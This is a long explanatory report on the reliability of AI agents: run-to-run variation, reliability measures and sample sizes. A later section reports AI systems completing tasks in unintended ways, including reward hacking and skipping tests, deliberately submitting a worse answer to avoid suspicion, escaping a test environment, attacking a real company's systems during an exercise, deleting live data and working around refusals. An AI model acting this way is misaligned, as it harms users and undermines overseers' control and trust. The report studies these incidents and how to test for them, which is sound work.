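Bjarnason and colleagues measured this kind of variation in coding agents. They used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software with automated tests to check each fix. They ran three models in two scaffolds each, with every combination tested at its recommended temperature and at zero. Each of the twelve resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total.

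Most published scores come from a single run through the tasks. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, so an apparent improvement of two or three points could be luck. Setting the temperature to zero, which switches off sampling, did not lower the standard deviation in any configuration, since rounding and server load still vary. One configuration's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting.

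Even a few points of variation in an average over 500 tasks matter, because averaging hides most of the variation in individual tasks. On a test of that size, the erratic agent from the table would have a total score with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, even though it could pass or fail any given task.

Comparing pass@k with pass^k shows how much an agent's results vary between attempts. The agent that fixed 34.4% of faults on the first attempt (pass@1) fixed 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Of the faults it fixed at least once, it fixed fewer than a third every time. A stronger agent, built on the model Devstral-2, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. It was much more consistent, but still failed at least once on about a third of the faults it could fix.

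Switching sampling off (greedy decoding) can also make an agent worse. The success rate of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. In the first scaffold, the standard deviation was 1.0 points with or without sampling, so greedy decoding reduced the agent's successes by about a third without making its results more stable. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference.

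In the first scaffold, half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by the fifth token with sampling on, and by the 56th with sampling off. In one case at temperature zero, two runs had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, steps through numbered pages of results. Both produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

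Bjarnason and colleagues take this as an example of a small difference that cascades through a run. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but one pair of runs can't show that the wording decided the result, because either run could have gone differently at many later points. To find out, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates.

Scores seem to vary less on tests that don't require a chain of actions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested several models five times on exam questions about project management, and the scores for each combination of model and prompt differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The models and questions were different from those in the agent tests, so this is weak evidence about how much of the variation comes from acting in many steps.

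### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate says nothing about how an agent got its results or what happens when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Measures | What the shop would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources | Does the same complaint lead to the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost? |
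| Robustness | Tool faults; changes of format; reworded requests | Does the agent still succeed when the database is slow, dates look different or the customer writes "busted"? |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? |
| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | How often does the agent break a rule, and how bad are the breaches? |

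An agent can take the same mix of actions in two runs but in a different order. Suppose a customer is owed a refund and a small credit as an apology. In one run the agent looks up the order, issues the refund and then issues the credit. In another it looks up the order but issues the credit before the refund. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. To score the order, the measure counts the fewest actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here two changes are needed in a sequence of three actions, so the score is 0.33.

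For each robustness measure, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when customers reword their requests scores 0.9. To test rewording, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five versions of every task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users.

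A test of this kind needs a baseline, because when a reworded request fails, the original might also have failed if it had been sent again. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures this effect in four models, which answered 6,596 wordings of 902 school maths questions twice, with greedy decoding and identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A drop of one or two points on reworded requests may therefore not be caused by the rewording. Agents vary more than that between runs, so the shop should run both versions more than once.

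In the fault test, Rabanser and colleagues select 20% of tool calls for a simulated failure, such as a timeout. But in their published pseudocode, the program that simulates the failure then automatically retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. This may partly explain why most agents score close to 1.

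One way to measure predictability is to ask the model after each task to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely the ratings match actual success rates, so tasks rated 80 should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful task has a higher rating than a failed one. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always gives a rating of 80 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help an employee who has time to check only a few refunds decide which ones to check. The Brier score covers both properties. It puts confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, averages the squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and subtracts that average from 1.

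Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Banks may want the stricter approach in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft linked to the industry body MLCommons. It adopts many of the same measures but rejects a combined score. It also calls for an institution to set the minimum acceptable result on each measure before the runs begin, which makes it harder to change the minimum afterwards.

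### What has improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while overall reliability improved only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The newest models broke far fewer rules in customer service than earlier ones, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when customers reworded their requests, but several lost much more on GAIA, where reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different web search.

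Calibration improved too, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench, and it got worse on GAIA in some recent models. Even on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence tasks raised most models' accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly.

Consistency barely changed, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The way the score is calculated may also explain part of this, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On the Princeton tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that succeeds 79.1% of the time. An agent with an average success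 rate of 16.7% scores at least 0.44 however erratic it is, while one that succeeds half the time can score as low as 0.

That can't be the full explanation, because the order of actions shows no clear progress either. On that measure, the four most accurate agents on the tracker score between 0.63 and 0.78, and the four least accurate score between 0.58 and 0.76.

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 models, the newest of them six months old. Two later papers on other models report more hopeful results. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests agents that diagnose the causes of system failures, using a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, with three runs per case. Moving to Sol mainly improved reliability. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in only some runs fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

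Milletarì and Kundu found something similar when they compared a model before and after extra training on business tasks. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, though the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Yet across all five kinds of business they tested, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes.

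These results can be reconciled with the Princeton findings, because a model's consistency falls as it goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, then rises as it goes from half the time to always. Whether a newer model looks more consistent than its predecessor therefore depends a good deal on how hard the test is for both. The shop can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent vary less, and would have to measure the agent's consistency on its own requests.

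The Princeton study is also fairly narrow, covering two benchmarks with one scaffold each. A language model judged the rule breaches. Only 26 airline tasks remained after the team removed the faulty ones, so each counts for almost 4 percentage points. The team set the temperature to zero where the models allowed it, which they say may overstate the reliability of agents that need sampling to perform best.

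### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the shop wants to claim that its agent sends a refund to the wrong account in less than 1% of cases. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs would be $0.99^n$. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the shop needs that chance to be 5% or less:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

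Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Fifty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and showing that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000. Milletarì and Kundu warn that when every run succeeds, the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, even though the failure rate is still uncertain.

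Those 299 runs must also resemble the agent's real work. If they all use the kettle message, they support a claim about the kettle message. For an average over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and $q$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which reflects random variation between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the part of the error that comes from $q$. If the shop tests ten tasks once each, the standard error is about 13 points for both the steady and the erratic agent. With five runs per task, it falls to about 6 points for the erratic agent but stays at 13 for the steady one, because the steady agent's repeat runs would give the same results. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 runs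 of each of 20 tasks, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too small.

If the shop only wants an overall failure rate, it should therefore run 299 different messages once each. It needs to repeat messages to find out whether the failures are steady or erratic, and a precise figure for a single task requires many repeats. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test for robots, reports that after ten trials the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50%, and 19 points for one near 90%. After 100 trials, the margins shrink to about 10 and 6 points.

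Comparing two agents is harder still, because both scores are noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16 \times (\text{standard deviation})^2}{(\text{gap})^2}$$

runs of each agent. Bjarnason and colleagues saw a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs through their 500 tasks. A gap of 2 points would then take 9 full runs of each agent, and a gap of 1 point would take 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) makes similar calculations for methods that automatically improve an agent's scaffold. A gap of 6.6 points needs 2 to 6 runs of each method, depending on the test, while a gap of 1.2 points needs between 33 and 181. Those three-figure counts are for gaps of a size that papers in the field do report.

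Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, show that a few runs can rank agents in the wrong order. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each. A typical pairing's results varied more from run to run than the six pairings' average results differed from one another. When they compared two agents on the same model using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling such agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

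Keeping the best of three attempts still reliably gave a better program than a single attempt did, after the few attempts that broke the task's rules were rejected. A team that only wants one good program can stop at three runs, but those runs don't show which agent is better.

### When a different route does not matter

Variation in the steps an agent takes matters less than variation in the result, and variation is useful for some work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They suggest leaving the steps out of the consistency score when flexibility is useful, since an agent that can reach a goal in several ways may handle obstacles better.

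The shop's agent can read the refund policy before or after it looks up the order, because neither step changes anything. The sequence matters when a step sends money, or when an employee has to check or reverse the run later. The customer may not notice whether a refund took 3 tool calls or 47, but the shop pays for the extra calls.

It would therefore make sense for the shop to compare only the calls that change something, including the order, amount and account involved. Two runs that match on those count as the same. The shop should still monitor the rest of each run, because Yagubyan's agents were right much less often on tasks where their sequence of tools varied, and such variation may be a sign that a request is difficult for the agent.

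## How agents complete tasks in ways nobody intended

By comparing the changes an agent makes in repeated runs, the shop can see how much the agent varies, but not whether those changes are what the shop wanted. Agents sometimes finish a task in a way their owners would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

Such routes look perverse to people because people bring many unstated assumptions to a task. An employee told to delete a spare copy of some files knows to keep the originals. An agent has only its context and its training to go on. Its training includes an enormous amount of text about how people handle files, orders and money, so the sensible action is usually the most probable one. But if the context suggests another action, or if training rewarded something slightly different, the most probable action can be one that no employee would consider.

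There are at least five ways for this to happen, and one run can combine several of them.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal or test while defeating its purpose. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program pass all its tests can mark the difficult tests to be skipped instead of fixing the program, so that the results list no failures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this shortcut as an example of a habit that a model can learn without any reasoning about how its work is scored.

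Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader checks only the result, an attempt that skipped the tests can score as high as one that fixed the fault. When training rewards this behavior, researchers call it reward hacking.

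A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a rare shortcut can take over. An agent attempts an honest repair in 95% of its runs and succeeds in 30% of those. In the other 5% it skips the tests, which always earns the reward. If each round of training makes the agent's next runs resemble its rewarded runs, the odds of a shortcut grow by the ratio of the two success rates:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^n$$

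The share of shortcuts rises from 5% to 15% after one round, 37% after two and 87% after four. If honest repairs succeeded 90% of the time, the share would reach only about 7% after four rounds, so the pressure toward shortcuts is strongest on tasks that the agent can't yet do. This happens even if the model has no intention to cheat, as long as the shortcut turns up occasionally and earns more reward than honest work.

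The problem is older than language models. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

The shop could cause the same problem by scoring its agent on how few customers reopen a complaint. An agent that refunded everyone who complained, whether or not their kettle was cracked, would get a nearly perfect score.

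A tester can catch much of this by keeping a second set of tests that the agent can't read or change. If the visible score rises and the hidden one doesn't, the agent is probably gaming the visible tests. Comparing the test files before and after each run also helps. Suspiciously good scores are a less reliable sign. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) cites a case from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the document in which the developer describes the model's tests and risks. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

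According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the solutions to the benchmark it was taking.

### Limits that nobody stated

The shop's agent gives late customers a full store credit because its instructions leave out a limit the owner took for granted, not because it is gaming a test.

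Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much more serious case. The company had given several Claude models practice exercises that required them to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but because of a setup mistake they did. The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name on the internet, and broke into that company's systems instead.

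The model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, but still treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise machine could reach it. When Anthropic later reran parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This is fairly good evidence that a missing limit contributed to the result.

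A tester can use the same method when an agent does something surprising. The tester adds the missing limit to the instructions and runs the task again several times. If the agent now stays within the limit, leaving it out was at least part of the cause. If the behavior continues, something else is causing it.

Finding missing limits before they cause harm is harder, because nobody can list everything an agent should not do. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told PBS that an agent free to choose its own methods will take actions that "technically satisfy the objective" but fall outside the intended scope. One option is to test the agent on tasks where the quickest route breaks a rule so obvious that nobody would write it down. In the shop, a test customer might ask the agent to send the refund to a friend's account.

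Repeating ordinary tasks would rarely expose such a problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six of this kind, about one in 23,500, across three incidents. At that rate, a test of 299 runs has only about a 1% chance of including one. A fourth incident was discovered in August, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

### Live systems treated as test systems

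Programmers try risky changes on a test copy because a command that is harmless there can ruin the live system, which they call production. An agent can tell the two apart only by the names, addresses and settings in its context, or by running a command to check.

In July 2026 a developer reported that Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had erased a live database. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the start of the developer's own post on Reddit, which complains that the agent "wiped my entire database" within ten minutes. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the post, explains what went wrong:

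1. The website used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through a series of saved steps called migrations.
2. To find out what structure the migrations produce, Prisma uses a scratch database, called the shadow database. It empties the scratch database and replays the migrations there.
3. The agent ran Prisma's comparison command, but gave the address of the live database as the shadow database.
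4. Prisma emptied the live database and started to rebuild it from an out-of-date folder of migrations.

The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. Two disappeared completely because the old migrations had never included them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The command shows that the agent put the live database's address in the wrong setting, which made Prisma treat that database as disposable. Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, but the command doesn't establish that. The agent's context may not have made clear which database the address belonged to, or the agent may have got the purpose of the setting wrong. Clearer database labels would help only in the first case.

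Agents have also deleted important data that they mistook for disposable copies. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code destroyed a website's live environment, including a database with years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a site. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had made the live environment look like duplicates that were safe to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that treated a developer's home directory as a temporary backup and erased it.

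The warning sign is that the agent runs a destructive command without first checking which system it will affect. A tester can safely provoke the mistake by setting up two practice databases, labeling one as live, and giving the agent a task in which their addresses are easy to confuse.

### The deletion of 48,218 files

In September 2026 a developer said on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer was repairing software that analyzes historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent's instructions were to copy the files that needed work, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

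*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that hold no files of their own and point to other folders on the disk. A junction looks like an ordinary folder, and any program that opens it gets the files from the folder it points to.

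For example, suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction that points to `project\prices`. A program that lists the contents of `mirror\prices` gets the names of the files in the live project. If it then deletes `mirror\prices\may.csv`, it deletes the live file, because there is only one file. A safe script checks whether each folder is a junction and, if so, removes the junction without going inside. By the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place and deleted the contents of the folders they pointed to. A safety check that every path started with `mirror` would not have prevented this.

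The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror, which the agent was supposed to delete, and the remaining 48,218 to the live project. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to step in. The agent's warning, which began "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something", came after the script had finished.

The script also damaged the folder where Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, stored the project's history. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted not keeping an up-to-date copy in an online repository.

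Nearly all of this comes from the developer, including the log, the division between mirror and live files, the role of the junctions and the agent's message. The Reddit post was gone by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the case on 25 September. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both draw on TechRadar's coverage, and Antipov links to the Reddit post, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the story. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost. The figures add up, but they would do so anyway if the developer got the number of live files by subtraction. How junctions work is the only part that anybody can check, and it makes the explanation plausible.

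If the account is accurate, the developer had stated the important limit, but the agent's script broke it because it treated pointers as ordinary folders. Previewing the list of files to be deleted would probably have revealed the mistake, because the list would have been more than seven times as long as expected.

### Pressing on past an obstacle

The agent in the September case wrote its own deletion script only because the existing script could not do the job. Improvising after a failure is much of what makes agents useful, but it becomes dangerous when an agent can reach things unrelated to its task. Futurism reports that a coding agent at the software company PocketOS responded to a problem with a login credential by deleting a storage volume. The founder's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation.

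In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a harmful software package on a public website during an exercise. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that worked. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the website removed it. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026.

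Anthropic uses the term "recklessness" for a willingness to keep going despite possible harm, and reports milder examples in its system cards. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, searched for users' credentials using low-level access to running programs. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 rationalized taking part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical.

To measure this tendency, Anthropic built an exercise that had no solution within the stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real system.

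The difference between the models may also be smaller than it looks, because the 80% figure comes from an exercise modeled on an incident in which Mythos 5 had already misbehaved. Discussing a separate set of audits, Anthropic warns that researchers tailor such scenarios to the models they study, and that other models might fail in a slightly different version.

A tester can look for this behavior by blocking the intended route. If the shop's refund tool returns "permission denied", the agent should report the problem or escalate the case. If it issues a store credit for the same amount instead, it has worked around the refusal. In the record of a run, any tool, account or address that first appears right after an error is worth checking.

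### Instructions lost in a long session

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. If a scaffold such as Codex's shortens a long conversation and leaves out "ask me before deleting anything", the model generates its next output from a context with no trace of that instruction.

For example, a supervisor at the shop might tell the agent on Monday morning to check with her before giving any credit above $20. The agent does so for 60 cases. The scaffold then shortens the conversation to a summary of those cases that leaves out her instruction, and the agent gives the 61st customer a $45 credit without anyone's approval. To the supervisor, the agent seems to have stopped obeying her for no reason.

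This cause is hard to confirm from outside. The September deletion looks like an example, because the agent left the original files alone for ten tasks and deleted them in the eleventh. But a script that follows junctions would have deleted the same files whether or not the instruction was still in the context. To find out, someone would need the exact text the model received just before it wrote the script.

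An agent with this problem follows a rule in short sessions and breaks it in long ones. To check for it, a tester can state the rule once at the beginning of each session, then make the same request either immediately or after 50 other tasks, several times each. If only the long sessions go wrong, the tester can look in the saved contexts to see whether the rule had dropped out. If it had, the shop can move it into the standing instructions that the scaffold supplies every time. If the rule was still there, the model gave it too little weight among everything that followed, and moving it may not be enough.

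### Experiments on reward-seeking

A model may skip a difficult test simply out of habit. A more general possibility is that it represents what its grader rewards and adjusts its behavior to match, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that does what its developers want.

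To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about the grader. They trained models further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though certain facts were true. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy was trained on documents in which these preferences were swapped. The researchers didn't use the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often treat such a statement as a test and respond accordingly.

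Both copies then faced the same situation. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{gap} = \text{promises broken if the grader rewards completion} - \text{promises broken if it rewards honesty}$$

The researchers ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, with about 300 attempts behind each figure:

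| Stage of training | Broken promises, grader rewards completion | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promises about as often before it received any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Those that described a grader that valued honesty lowered the rate to 9%. The late version could keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

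A second set of experiments used harmless preferences about coding style, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding tests, model versions from later in training sided with the grader more strongly on average. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the gap stayed small and changed little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model favor the grader in particular, and not just follow whatever authority the documents described.

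To check the method, the researchers tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had taken up reward hacking less strongly.

Reading a model's reasoning would not have been enough to find this reward-seeking. In tests for it, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Sometimes the reasoning is explicit, as in one hand-picked example where the user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the context described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

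These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released. That model is also old now, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also cite the Claude Fable 5 card, which reports that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its training environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior. Neither result shows how often a released model prioritizes satisfying a grader over helping its user.

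### Software faults or training

Many programmers see incidents like the September deletion as ordinary mistakes by whoever set up the agent. Most commenters in the Reddit discussion blamed the developer for not following basic practices such as keeping a remote copy. Antipov makes a similar point about the July database incident, in which the agent could run destructive commands on a live system without isolation, restricted permissions or a person's confirmation.

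When an agent deletes the wrong files, the technical details often suggest an ordinary software bug. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user's report on OpenAI's forum, describes how a Codex agent tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently deleted the contents of the whole workspace. The command had passed through two command-line programs, and the user thinks the folder's name got lost on the way. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a variable collision, a familiar bug in which a script uses one name for two different things, and the same script would have deleted the same files if a person had written it.

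Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models' behavior doesn't match what people intend. The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, and in their reasoning they repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic changed its mind and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

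The main reason was a set of experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same tool results without the earlier context, were also much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that allowed it to continue.

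These experiments also made the July report less reassuring. In one episode it described, the most recent of the three models stopped when it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that episode from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

Permissions alone can't explain why different models behave differently in the same environment. The gap between 80% and 30% in Anthropic's exercise must come from the models, even if the exercise exaggerates it, and so must the gap between early and late versions of o3. Still, rewards may not have taught all of these behaviors. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced the biased reasoning, but Anthropic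 could not identify a single root cause.

The evidence that training is the cause is therefore strong for grader-pleasing in the o3 experiments, moderate for recklessness, and weak for the file deletions, which a scripting error or a misplaced address is enough to explain. Even where training affects how often an agent takes a harmful route, the damage the agent can do depends on what it has access to. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

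To find out which explanation fits its agent, a team can change one thing at a time. If three different models all make the same mistake in the same setup, the setup is the more likely cause. If one model makes the mistake far more often than the others, changing the model may help, although the team should still remove any access the task doesn't need.

### When the unforeseen route is better

The flexibility that lets an agent get around a limit can also help it find a better answer. The loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found in the flight-booking test had much the same cause as the shop's late credits. In both cases, the written policy ruled out one way of getting a result but not another. The customer would have been pleased, though an airline might have wanted to close the loophole.

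Agents sometimes act in unexpected but helpful ways after a mistake. According to their developers, the agents that erased the July database and the September files both reported the damage themselves, in plain terms. An agent that went on to its next task without reporting the damage could have made recovery harder, for instance by writing new files over the space the deleted ones had occupied.

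Tests should allow for good solutions that nobody expected. If the shop's test accepts only the expected sequence of actions, it will fail an agent that finds a better one. But checking only the final state of the database will pass an agent that got there by improper means. So a person should read the runs that passed in an unusual way, and the runs that failed but left the customer better off.

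Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent looks up her order and finds that she paid twice. It refunds the second payment, although nobody wrote an instruction about double payments. The shop would probably be pleased and might add the rule to its instructions, but it would be less pleased if the agent had found the second payment by searching through other customers' orders.

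## Why autonomy makes variation and surprise more costly

If the shop's agent only drafted its decisions, an employee could stop an undeserved credit or a refund on the wrong order before any money moved. An agent that acts on its own writes the mistake into the shop's database, then bases its next choice on the altered data. Autonomy doesn't make the first mistake more likely, but it lets the mistake do more damage before someone catches it.

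### How a small difference grows

Hydari and Iqbal describe a run as a series of states, each of which includes the conversation so far and the condition of outside systems. Random token sampling directly affects only the model's current output. But that output leads to an action that changes the state, and the model produces its next output from the new state.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle had also bought a $45 kettle four months earlier, as order A098. Two runs on the same complaint could go like this:

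| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Searches for order A173 | Searches for the customer's email address |
| Result | One kettle, $60, delivered nine days ago | Two kettles, with the older one listed first |
| Action | Refunds $60 | Treats the claim as late and gives a $45 store credit on A098 |
| Customer's next message | "Thank you" | "I asked for my money back" |
| Agent's response | Closes the case | Finds a credit already issued for a cracked kettle and closes the case as resolved |

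The runs first differ in a search, which changes nothing in the database. The agent in Run B then makes one mistake, about which kettle the customer means. By the second message, the agent is using the record of that mistake as a reason to turn the customer away.

The loop can also bring both runs to the same result. If the agent in Run B noticed that a kettle delivered four months ago is unlikely to have just arrived cracked, it would refund A173 and both customers would end up with $60. The harm from a small difference therefore depends heavily on how often the agent catches it.

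### Compounding and repair

Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they matter. The chance that a task of $n$ steps succeeds is

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and repairs none of its errors, it completes a four-step refund 96% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time, and it can take on a task ten times as long, 1,000 steps, before its success rate falls to 37%.

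An agent needs a sign that something is wrong before it can repair a mistake. A coding agent that breaks a program often gets a failed test or an error message, which goes into its context and can prompt another attempt. When the shop's agent refunds the wrong order, the payment system returns "refund issued", just as it would for the right one. An agent that is good at fixing code may therefore repair far fewer of its mistakes in customer service.

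### Half-lives and time horizons

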